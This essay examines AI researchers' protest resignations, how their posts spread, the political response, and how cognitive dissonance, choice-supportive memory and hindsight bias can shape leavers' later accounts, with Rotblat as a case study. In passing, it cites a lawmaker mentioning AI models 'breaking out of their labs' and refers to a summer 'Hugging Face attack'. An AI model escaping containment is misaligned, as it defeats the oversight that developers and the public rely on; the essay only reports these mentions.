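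The median result is the better guide to what will probably happen to one person's post, but the mean matters more for judging whether public resignations are worthwhile overall, because a single huge success can make up for many failures. Someone who resigns can therefore expect her post to get little attention and still sensibly think it worth publishing. Counting the people who were disappointed would not show that they had overrated public resignation as a strategy.

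These three posts are a very small sample, and they are ones that people remember. If 17 other posts had drawn 50,000 views each, the median of all 20 would be 50,000 and the mean about 5.4 million. Views are also a poor measure of influence, since one person can view a post several times and may disagree with it.

### Why one post spread so much further

Leike was more senior than Coxon, and Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, was far more famous. But Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better. The public had become more receptive to warnings about AI companies. In early 2026, surveys began to show majority opposition to the data centres these companies were building. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices.

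In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. Lambert thinks that events such as the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's claimed breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations had since made such warnings more likely to spread. If so, Leike's post might have spread just as far if he had written it in September 2026.

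Once a post starts to spread, its popularity can make it spread further. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices instead of relying on their own judgement. Suppose people decide one after another whether to take a warning seriously. Each person can see all the earlier decisions and has a private impression that is right two times out of three. The first two take the warning seriously. The third thinks it is nonsense, but two impressions outweigh one, so she sensibly goes along with them. Everyone after her also goes along, whatever their own impressions, so their decisions add no new information.

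If the first two people disagree, their impressions cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that a pair are both right is 4/9, and that both are wrong 1/9, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer in (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9), or one case in five, even though everyone has reasoned sensibly. A million people may seem to agree when only two relied on their own impressions.

Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Either kind of cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views are no reason to think he is more likely to be right than Sharma or Leike.

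Timing probably doesn't explain everything. Opinion on data centres was already turning when Sharma resigned, yet his post got only about a million views. The messages also differed. Leike complained about his company's priorities, so Lichtenberg overstates the similarity when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, and Lambert himself stresses that fear spreads easily.

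Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to share his post, which Lambert calls normal practice. But he thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread.

### What followed Coxon's post

Politicians responded within a day. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Republican senator Ted Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Left-wing senator Bernie Sanders said that Americans wanted to pause AI development until there were clear safety standards. Lichtenberg adds that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg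 found no such quick response from both left and right to the earlier warnings he compared.

It's reasonable to credit Coxon with prompting these statements, but harder to credit him with changing the law. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that his post had brought three senators from opposite ends of the debate together on the same bill. However, International Business Times reported that Cruz and Sanders had been working on legislation separately. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the post "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill that already existed. Cruz recalled that Elon Musk had told him the year before that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity. These politicians seem mainly to have used the post to press for things they already wanted.

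They had other reasons to act. Lori Trahan, another Democrat, mentioned models "breaking out of their labs" as well as the resignations. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the employees' petition on pacing AI development. Coxon himself wrote, in the Turkish version of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that warning shots like the attack had made agreements on pace between American laboratories more feasible.

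The companies had also started to act before Coxon resigned. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), published two days after his post, noted that they had paused some evaluations to add more monitoring. Anthropic had announced its pause on 31 August, eight days before he resigned, and OpenAI had announced a pause in training earlier in August. His post is more likely to have influenced the calls for a slowdown that heads of AI companies made in the following days, though they were also responding to the summer's incidents and may have been preparing to speak anyway.

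To judge how much a post achieved, one would compare the chance of a result with and without it. As an invented example, suppose the chance that Congress would pass an AI safety law within a year depended on the attack and the post like this:

| | No post | Post |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 4% |
| Attack | 20% | 40% |

The post adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a law if the attack happens, but only 2 if it doesn't. The attack adds 36 points if there is also a post. These contributions add up to 56 points, but the attack and the post together raised the chance by only 38, so they can't both be separate shares of the credit. A leaver could truthfully claim to have doubled the chance of a law, and a critic could truthfully reply that she would have achieved almost nothing without the attack.

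### Whether pressure on companies works

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers, argues that pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. He wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out, while journalists and campaigners apply pressure from outside. He thinks this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear losing staff who conclude they are working for the bad guys. He also argues that events may move too fast to wait for legislation.

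One of his examples is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and promoted privately. It would have let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and it would have overridden many state laws. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. But by Wiblin's account, the changes it had described still would not let states halt training, which he considers the most important issue. As in Kokotajlo's case, the company conceded something relatively easy to give up.

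Wiblin does not attribute this concession to a resignation. He urges people at Anthropic to keep objecting from inside, so the example supports speaking up more than leaving. He also discusses OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI cited a breach of trust but would not say exactly what it was, and Wiblin thought the reasons the researchers say they heard were probably a pretext. If he is right, a company may respond to pressure by removing people instead of changing its behaviour.

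Sceptics can accept that a resignation gets attention and still doubt that it does any good. Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere but considers complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He would rather people debated risks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but observes that the public has latched onto one of the most extreme views. If he is right, someone who resigns could have an enormous effect and make policy worse. Shapiro similarly argued that in government, an inflammatory protest can make the debate about a complicated policy less intelligent, especially if officials can't answer it without revealing secrets.

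Resigning can also do harm inside the organisation, whether or not the public pays attention. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he left, and a laboratory may replace a worried researcher with someone who objects less. Such losses are much more predictable than a post reaching 100 million views. Most of the employees who signed the Maven letter avoided these losses because they got the contract dropped while keeping their jobs, and they could still object to the next contract.

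## How the decision to leave changes what the leaver believes

A researcher who resigns in protest usually had reasons to stay. Suppose she had a good salary, liked her colleagues and thought she had a one-in-five chance of getting a dangerous test postponed, but also thought the company was reckless. Once she has left, everything good about the job counts against her decision. She can't get the salary or the influence back, so it is uncomfortable to think about them. But she can come to believe that nobody would have listened to her anyway, and that the company was worse than she had realised. These beliefs make her loss seem smaller and the choice look easier than it was.

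Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this process. Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, wrote in *Cognitive Dissonance*, an article for general readers, that dissonance drives people to change their opinions or conduct much as hunger drives them to eat. The researcher could feel better by thinking worse of the company, but she could also ask for her job back, decide that the money never mattered, or tell herself that her manager had left her no choice. The theory doesn't specify which of these she will do, so it is hard to test on one person. When Coxon says that the money barely figured in his decision, he may have come to think so afterwards, or he may not care much about money.

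The decision to leave can change someone's beliefs only after she has made it, so it can't explain the alarm that led her to resign. If she warned her manager in March and resigned in June, the resignation did not cause the warning. But it could affect what she believes about the company a year later and what she remembers of her reasons for leaving.

### Four conditions that a public resignation meets

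Psychologists have proposed several conditions that should make people justify a choice more strongly. A public resignation meets four of them:

| Condition | Why it should matter | How a public resignation meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Someone who had to act can blame whoever forced her | The leaver decided to go, unlike an employee whom the company dismissed |
| Cost | The more she gave up, the more she has to justify | She loses her salary, her colleagues and often shares |
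| Publicity | Other people know what she did and would notice if she changed her mind | She published her reasons under her own name |
| No way back | She can't correct a mistake by reversing the choice | A company is unlikely to rehire someone who has publicly accused it |

Coxon's resignation met all four conditions unusually well. He left by choice, shortly before his shares would have vested, and more than 100 million views made it hard to return quietly. If the theory is right, anyone in his position would be under strong pressure to keep believing that leaving was right. This prediction is not evidence of how Coxon himself has responded to that pressure.

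If a leaver gave up a lot to resign, that shows she was sincere at the time, but it also gives her a sacrifice to justify. Her later statements may therefore be less reliable than those of someone who gave up little. This depends on the theory being true, and some of the experiments behind it have not held up well.

### Choosing between two products

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) reports the psychologist Jack Brehm's classic experiment on what people think after a choice. At the University of Minnesota, 225 female students rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Brehm told most of them that they could keep one of two products as payment. He then boxed the chosen product and put it with the student's belongings, so that she would believe it was hers. Later she rated all eight again.

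The students came to like the chosen product more and the rejected one less. The gap between the two widened by 0.92 points when they had been almost equally attractive at first and by 0.62 points when one had been clearly better, but the difference between these figures was not statistically significant. Other students also read reports on the good and bad points of the products they had chosen between. Their gap widened by 0.79 points after a close choice and 0.11 after an easy one, and this difference was significant. Brehm also gave 30 students a product without letting them choose, and they did not come to like it more, so owning a product was not enough to explain the change.

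In the close choices without reports, the rejected product's rating fell by 0.66 points, while the chosen product's rose by only 0.26. If resigning works similarly, a leaver may come to think considerably worse of the laboratory without becoming especially enthusiastic about her new life.

Brehm distinguished the difficulty of a choice from the dissonance it causes. Choosing between two identical cars is hard, but the buyer gives up nothing by not choosing the other. By the same reasoning, a researcher who moves from one AI laboratory to a very similar one has little to justify, while one who gives up the work altogether has a lot to justify. Brehm had a little evidence for this from 30 students who happened to choose between similar products, such as a toaster and a grill. In three of the four small groups they fell into, the gap between their ratings of the two products narrowed after the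 choice instead of widening.

### How fixed preferences can seem to change

For about fifty years, psychologists treated widening gaps like Brehm's as proof that choosing changes what people want. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the gap can widen even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise and a choice provides more information about what the person already preferred.

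Suppose 600 researchers rate how strongly they would prefer leaving their laboratory to staying. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means they would rather stay. Half of them actually prefer leaving by 2 points, the other half prefer staying by 2 points, and these preferences never change. But the researchers rate carelessly, so each rating is equally likely to be 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high.

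In the first survey, 200 of them give a rating of zero. They look undecided, but 100 prefer leaving and rated it 2 points too low, while the other 100 prefer staying and rated leaving 2 points too high. Each then does what he or she really prefers and fills in the survey again. This time the errors are as likely to be high as low, so they cancel out on average:

| Number | Real preference for leaving | First rating | Choice | Average second rating |
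|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2 | 0 | Leave | +2 |
| 100 | −2 | 0 | Stay | −2 |

The people in both groups felt the same throughout, but they seem to have moved 2 points towards whatever they chose, as though they had talked themselves into it.

The same mistake can occur in experiments without a second rating. In a 2007 study that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two stickers that they had seemed to like equally. The experimenters then offered the rejected sticker against a third that the child had also seemed to like equally. Only 37 percent took the rejected sticker, compared with 53 percent of children who had made no first choice. We would expect a low figure even if the children had not come to like the rejected sticker less, as they seem to have done. If a child has some order of preference among stickers A, B and C, and picks A over B, the order must be ABC, ACB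 or CAB. C comes before B in two of the three, so we would expect only about a third of the children to pick B.

Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half made this choice before the second ranking, as in the usual experiment. The others chose after both rankings, so their choice could not have influenced either. In this second group, the chosen print still gained 1.75 places on the rejected one, compared with 2.20 in the first, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

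Brehm also left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. He said that including them would not have changed his main results. Researchers following Brehm often left out such people from the first group only. But when Chen and Risen did the same, their data seemed to show a significant effect of choosing, because this removed the people whose second rankings were most likely to move the other way.

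They then ran a second experiment with 100 students, who knew they would get the print they chose. The chosen print gained 1.94 places when students chose between the two rankings and 0.94 when they chose after both. That difference just missed the usual standard of significance, so choosing may have had some effect of its own. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* argues that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof is incorrect as stated. But the rankings of students who had not yet chosen still moved toward their later choice, and an error in the proof cannot explain that shift.

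Studies of leavers would face the same difficulty. Suppose a survey found that people thought much worse of a laboratory a year after resigning than they had a month before. Resigning may have changed their minds, or they may have been more critical than they admitted in the first survey, especially if they feared that their employer would see it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could survey the staff twice before anyone resigned. If future leavers' opinions fell as much between those two surveys as other leavers' opinions fell after resigning, there would be little reason to attribute the change to resigning.

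### What better experiments found

Many psychologists redesigned their experiments after Chen and Risen's criticism. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. They found that choosing changed preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is between the conventional benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). They found no evidence that the result came from journals publishing only the successful experiments.

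The change can also last. People who had chosen between imaginary holiday destinations still showed the change two and a half to three years later, but only if they had made the choices themselves.

Choosing doesn't always have this effect. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between lotteries for real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was randomly assigned to be obviously better or obviously worse. Almost everyone could be expected to reject the target when the other lottery was better and take it when the other was worse, whatever their tastes. Later the participants chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously taken or rejected it.

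Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result is less relevant to resigning than it may seem, because the first choice in their study was easy. Participants turned down an obviously worse lottery, so they had little dissonance to relieve. Alós-Ferrer and Granic deliberately did not test harder choices, such as a researcher's decision to leave a job with real advantages. Their result does suggest that leaving would lower her opinion of the laboratory only if she also gave up something she valued.

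Enisman and colleagues therefore provide the best reason to expect some self-justification after a resignation. But their figure of 0.40 can't be assumed to apply to beliefs about dangerous technology, because participants in such experiments typically rate how much they like things. A leaver could become fonder of her decision, and even of her former laboratory's rivals, without changing her estimate of the chance of an accident. On the other hand, students choosing art prints had very little to justify. An experiment on people who gave up their careers might find a larger effect, or none.

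### Arguing against one's own opinion

In other dissonance experiments, people argue for something they oppose. For example, a student who thinks tuition fees are too high might write an essay in favour of raising them. If she freely chose to write it, the theory predicts that she will feel uncomfortable about it and become less opposed to higher fees. If the experimenter told her to write it, she can blame him and keep her opinion.

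Being paid to do something, like being ordered to do it, should leave people with less need to justify it by changing their beliefs. In the earliest experiments of this kind, people tended to change their opinions more after a small reward than after a large one, since a large reward was reason enough to say something they did not believe. A leaver with a better-paid job waiting might likewise feel little need to think that her old laboratory was terrible, because she could say that she left for the money.

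Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. The experiment was worth repeating because the 1983 study on which they based their design had only ten students in each group but reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, six times the size of the effect Enisman and colleagues found for choosing.

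The students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which they believed a university committee would read before deciding. Most of them had to argue for higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and had them sign a form saying so, and simply told others to begin. A third group was free to refuse, but wrote about a neutral subject. Most students had also given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, on a scale from 1 to 9:

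| Task | Average change in favour of the policy | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for it, free to refuse | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| Argue for it, told to begin | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Write about something neutral, free to refuse | 0.47 | 2.14 |

Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, rating their freedom at 6.5 out of 9 compared with 4.4 among the others, but they did not change their opinions significantly more. This is a serious problem for the theory, according to which free choice makes people responsible for their essays and so gives them something to justify.

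Both groups who had argued for higher fees became about half a point less opposed than the group that wrote about a neutral subject. They also reported feeling more conflicted while writing, at about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.9. So the students may have changed their minds to relieve discomfort, as the theory holds, but without needing to feel that they had freely chosen to write. Or they may have been persuaded by arguments they thought of while writing. Neither group came close to supporting higher fees, and their average opinion afterwards was still between 2 and 3 out of 9.

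This result makes it much less clear that a leaver will justify herself more because she resigned freely. The students were only thinking about a short essay, and those the experimenter told to begin could still have refused. A stronger difference, such as that between resigning and being dismissed, might matter more. But that claim needs evidence beyond the older essay experiments, many of which had about 20 people in each group.

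Psychologists found in 1959 and 1966 that people who had to go through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than people who had a mild one. Chen and Risen think these experiments avoid their objection because everyone agreed to the initiation, so the severe one did not weed out less enthusiastic people. Someone who gives up a lot to resign from a laboratory might similarly become more attached to the cause she resigned for. Nobody has shown this, and the objection does apply to real resignations, because when leaving means giving up a lot, only the most committed people leave.

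Choosing between attractive options therefore seems to change people's preferences moderately, and arguing for a position seems to change their opinions slightly. Meeting all four conditions is weaker evidence of a leaver's bias than the list suggests, even though it makes the leaver look like an ideal case of self-justification.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Some more direct evidence about irreversible decisions comes from *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), in which Harvard students took a photography course. Each student took 12 personally meaningful photographs, made large prints of two of them and gave one print up. Some students had a few days to swap the prints. For the others the choice was final, because the experimenter said she was sending the rejected print to England straight away.

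Over the following days, students with a final choice came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than students who could still swap did. The difference lasted for several days after the chance to swap had expired. Gilbert and Ebert think people first try to change whatever disappoints them and learn to like it only when they can't. For example, someone who can still return a cramped sports car keeps noticing how small it is, while someone who is stuck with it may decide it feels like a space capsule.

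Other students had to predict how much they would like their prints, and they expected to like them equally whether their choice was final or could be changed. In a further survey, 66 percent of 89 people said they would rather take part in an experiment where they could change their minds, although that version left people less satisfied.

Gilbert and Ebert ran another experiment to rule out the possibility that the students with a final choice had just chosen more carefully. In this one, people learned whether they could exchange an art poster only after choosing it. Again, only those who could not exchange their poster came to like it more. The samples were small, with 12 or 13 choosers in each group for the photographs and 14 or 15 for the posters, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

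A public resignation is hard to reverse, like the choice made by the students in Gilbert and Ebert's study whose other print was on its way to England. Someone who takes unpaid leave, or resigns without giving a reason, can still imagine going back, so she has a reason to keep asking whether the laboratory is really so bad. Someone who has published an accusation has little practical use for that question. If she is like Gilbert and Ebert's students, she will also fail to foresee that this will make her surer about leaving. Six months later she may notice that she feels much surer and take this as a sign that she has learned something, when she would have become surer even if she had learned nothing.

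A leaver whose beliefs change may have learned something, as Zarkesh may have from conversations after leaving Anthropic. To tell whether she learned something or adjusted her beliefs to fit her decision, one could ask what new fact or argument changed her mind. If she can name one that would also persuade somebody who never worked for her former employer, it doesn't matter much that she was glad to find it.

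Gilbert and Ebert also identify a weakness in dissonance theory. It can explain why people are more satisfied with final choices, since certainty about an outcome makes it easier to accept. But it could equally have explained the opposite result, because a student who could have swapped her print and didn't has in a sense chosen it twice, so she should have more to justify. Similarly, people who apply the theory to resignations can say that a leaver who becomes more critical of her former employer is justifying an irreversible choice, and that one who becomes less critical is relieving her guilt about abandoning her colleagues. Since the theory can explain both changes, the fact that it explains one of them is not evidence that the leaver is biased.

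### When the warning becomes a job

Some people who resign in protest explain their reasons once and then do something else. Others become campaigners, write books or join organisations that work on AI safety. This work requires them to argue repeatedly against their former employers, and arguing for a position can change what the speaker believes.

The best evidence comes from debating competitions, where teams are randomly assigned a side to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found that debaters came to believe the side they had been given, which they could not have chosen for being more convincing. In the essay experiment, students also moved towards the view they argued for, even when they had not freely chosen to argue for it.

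Unlike these debaters and students, leavers mostly argue for what they already believe, so their beliefs have less far to shift, but they may still become more certain. Vaidis and colleagues gave their comparison group a neutral essay rather than one supporting the students' own opinions, because writing in support of an opinion may strengthen it. A campaigner who gives the same talk fifty times has practised finding reasons for alarm and has had little occasion to look for reasons against it.

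A paid job adds a financial motive. Suppose a former researcher now works for a group that warns about AI, and she finds evidence that the danger is much smaller than she thought. If she accepts it, she may have to disappoint her donors, find other work and admit in public that she gave up her old career over a smaller danger than she had believed. She could avoid this without lying, just by checking reassuring evidence a little more strictly than alarming evidence.

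Even a slight difference of this kind can add up. In an invented example, she starts by putting the danger at 30 percent. Every year brings one piece of alarming evidence, which should double her odds, and one equally strong piece of reassuring evidence, which should halve them. Anyone who treated both fairly would still be at 30 percent after five years. But suppose she divides her odds by only 1.5 when the news is good. Her odds then grow by a factor of 2 / 1.5 each year, and after five years they are

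(0.30 / 0.70) × (2 / 1.5)⁵ ≈ 1.81,

which is a probability of 64 percent. She has considered every piece of evidence and never moved in the wrong direction, but she is now more than twice as worried as the evidence warrants.

The same effect pushes a company spokesperson's beliefs in the opposite direction. If he started at 30 percent and discounted the alarming evidence just as slightly, he would be at 9 percent after five years. He and the former employee would have read the same reports, and each would probably think the other was dishonest. The spokesperson may also have started with no strong opinion, like a debater who has just learned which side to argue. He usually has more money at stake too, especially if the company pays him partly in shares. So it would be inconsistent to dismiss a former employee because a safety group pays her salary, but accept a company's reassurances from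 someone on the company's payroll.

Some jobs in AI safety also reward accuracy. A forecaster who predicts a disaster by a certain date will lose readers if nothing happens, though a campaigner who warns of an unspecified catastrophe can keep doing so indefinitely. Leavers also take jobs that reward different conclusions. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, which gave him an incentive to believe that a more careful company could build advanced AI responsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo went on to lead a non-profit that publishes forecasts of AI development, so he has no such company to defend.

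The job doesn't show what caused the belief in either case, since people look for jobs that suit the opinions they already have. A leaver's earlier writings can help show which beliefs came first. Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so what he believed then about the pace of AI can't have come from justifying his resignation or needing his present job. Those motives could explain only the beliefs he has added or become more certain of since he left.

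## Leavers' later accounts, checked against records

A leaver's memory of why she resigned can change along with her opinion of the company. She may explain her resignation many times, to journalists, new colleagues or a committee of inquiry, and each time she knows more about what happened after she left. Her explanation becomes a vindication narrative when she uses those later events to show that leaving was right. Such a narrative may be accurate, but common memory errors push people's accounts toward vindication even when they are trying to be honest.

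### How an honest account drifts

Suppose an engineer resigns in March. She writes to a friend that the company's testing is sloppy, although her own team does careful work, and that she puts the chance of a serious accident that year at one in ten. An accident happens in November. The following spring she tells an interviewer that the whole company was careless and that she left because she could see the accident coming. She believes this, but her letter shows that she has forgotten her own team's careful work and now remembers a one-in-ten risk as something she expected.

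People tend to remember what they chose as better, and what they rejected as worse, than it seemed at the time, a bias called choice-supportive memory. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had people choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, that each had good and bad features. Participants later tended to attribute the good features to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the other. Henkel and Mather (2007) misled some people about which option they had chosen, and their memories favoured the option they believed they had picked. Although none of these participants had given up a job, the results suggest that at least part of the bias arises when people look back. A leaver who judged her employer fairly on the day she resigned could therefore still misremember it later.

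Remembering a worry as an expectation is hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. For outcomes they thought had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had.

The Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Knew It All Along…Didn’t I?’* describes three levels of hindsight bias distinguished by the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs. People misremember what they predicted, believe the event had to happen, and believe they could have foreseen it. The engineer could avoid the first error by rereading her letter and still make the second. She might accept that she had put the risk at one in ten, but conclude that her estimate was too low because the accident was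 bound to happen.

In *Hindsight bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) trace the bias partly to ordinary thinking and partly to motives, such as wanting the world to seem orderly and wanting to avoid blame. After an accident, a leaver would probably like to think that anyone could have foreseen it, while her former manager would probably like to think that nobody could. Her listeners have no such stake, but they also know about the accident, so they may overrate her old warning and share her error when they agree that she saw it coming.

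Roese and Vohs report that people show less hindsight bias after considering other explanations for what happened. The engineer could ask herself whether sloppy testing caused the accident or whether something else did, such as a faulty part from a supplier. If the part caused it, the accident is weak evidence about the testing she complained of.

### What forecasters say when they are wrong

Sometimes the disaster doesn't happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting predictions from experts on politics and asking them about the results. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he catalogued the ways in which experts who had been wrong defended the thinking behind their predictions. Several of them would also suit someone who had resigned over a danger that has not materialised:

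| Defence | How a leaver might use it |
|---|---|
| Almost right | "They came within an hour of a disaster" |
| Only early | "It hasn't happened yet, but it will" |
| The conditions changed | "They tightened the rules after I warned them" |
| The right mistake | "It was better to warn too soon than too late" |

Any of these defences can be true. Some of Tetlock's experts had expected Canada to break up, and in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point. The third defence is especially plausible for a warning, since the point of a warning is to get people to prevent the predicted outcome.

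Tetlock was suspicious because experts used these arguments selectively. Those who had been wrong often said they had nearly been right, but those who had been right seldom said they had nearly been wrong. Readers can check a leaver's account for the same pattern. If she counts a near miss as support for her warning, she should also count it against herself when a test she had called worthless catches a dangerous fault just in time.

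### Warnings that cannot fail

A leaver who gives no date has no need of these defences. In an invented example, she says there is a 60 percent chance of a serious accident at her old laboratory within three years, and the company says 10 percent. An outsider thinks each is equally likely to be right. If three years pass without an accident, his confidence in her figure should fall to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 31%.

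If there is an accident, the probability that she was right should rise to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86 percent. But if she had said only that an accident would happen sooner or later, three years without one would hardly count against her.

A vague warning is easy to fulfil. If a leaver says that AI companies are heading for trouble, many kinds of incident will seem to fit. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of such an incident each month. The chance of at least one in three years is then 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84 percent, even if the leaver had no special knowledge.

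A date doesn't always make a claim checkable. Coxon's post said that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. If everyone is still alive in 2031, that won't show he was wrong about what they believed or about what could have happened.

Someone who warns of a disaster may have honest reasons for not giving a date, but can often still say what outsiders would find now if the warning is right. An engineer who discovers that a bridge is missing half its bolts doesn't know when it will fall, and it would be a mistake to ignore her until she gives a date. But she can show people where the bolts are missing.

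### Joseph Rotblat's two stories

Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, gave one of the most admired accounts of leaving dangerous work. He didn't resign in protest in the full sense, because he said nothing publicly when he left. He gave his reasons four decades later in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), when he had long been a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons.

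In Rotblat's account, he joined the Manhattan Project to stop Germany from being the only country with the bomb. In March 1944 he was living at Los Alamos with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day in the fight against Germany. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

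The intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat wrote that he could easily refute it, because the agents had invented conversations and put dates on them. The chief admitted the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell no one why he was leaving. They agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing all his documents disappeared on the train from Washington to New York, and nobody ever found it.

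Martin Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reported that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with some aspects of his account, and considered how the contradictions could have arisen. Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, challenges the simplest version of the story, that Rotblat walked out on principle, and argues that he was pushed out.

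Brown's explanation begins with some French scientists whom the British had brought into the project. By December 1944 Germany no longer occupied France, and the scientists wanted to go home and see their old boss, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves feared they would take secrets with them. The dispute gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone who wasn't British from his team, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish nationality.

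The timing fits both explanations. Stan Norris, who has written about Groves's career, commented on Wellerstein's post that Groves became sure there was no German bomb only around the beginning of December. So the French dispute and the news about Germany arose within weeks of each other, and either could explain a departure that month. Both explanations could also be true. Rotblat may have asked to leave for moral reasons, and Chadwick may have agreed readily because it solved a problem for him. A dated letter showing which of them raised the subject first would be much better evidence than the date of the voyage.

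Chadwick had another reason to be pleased. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, quotes him as seeing "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return to Liverpool, because nobody else in England had as much experience with the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Brown now calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but "no less noble".

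Rotblat's essay also makes his break with nuclear physics seem quicker than it was. He wrote that working on the bomb had convinced him to choose for himself how people would use his research, so he turned to medicine and spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college. According to Brown, however, he decided on this only after the bombing of Japan in August 1945, and he didn't start at the medical college until 1950. In between, he helped to rebuild the Liverpool department and won funding for a large new accelerator. Wellerstein adds that he taught nuclear physics to people who he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. According to Cambridge University Library's catalogue of his papers, wartime and post-war work on "Tube Alloys", the code name for the British bomb project, makes up a large part of the nuclear material. Rotblat doesn't deny this in the essay, but a reader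 might not guess it.

Groves's remark at dinner is harder to assess. Norris used Groves's appointment book to work out that the dinner probably took place in the last week of March, about eight months before Rotblat left. If the remark was decisive, Rotblat waited a long time to act on it. He explained the delay in his essay, saying he left only when the German threat had gone. But the dinner makes a better story than an intelligence report, and it may have come to seem more important over the years.

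Rotblat's own accounts also differ. In the essay, his fear of a German bomb faded as he saw how long the Americans were taking. In a 1998 interview, which another reader quoted in reply to Norris, he said he had realised this "as soon as I came to Los Alamos", but had stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. One would expect hindsight bias to move the doubt to the beginning. The later version makes him look more perceptive but not more principled, since it means he worked on the bomb for most of a year while thinking his main reason for doing so was probably mistaken. The change could also just be loose wording in an interview.

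The discrepancies could have several innocent explanations. Rotblat was recalling events from forty years earlier and had lost the documents that he could have checked, although a small group of his papers from Los Alamos did survive, according to the Cambridge catalogue. He also warned readers at the start of the essay that he had left out personal matters, and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant".

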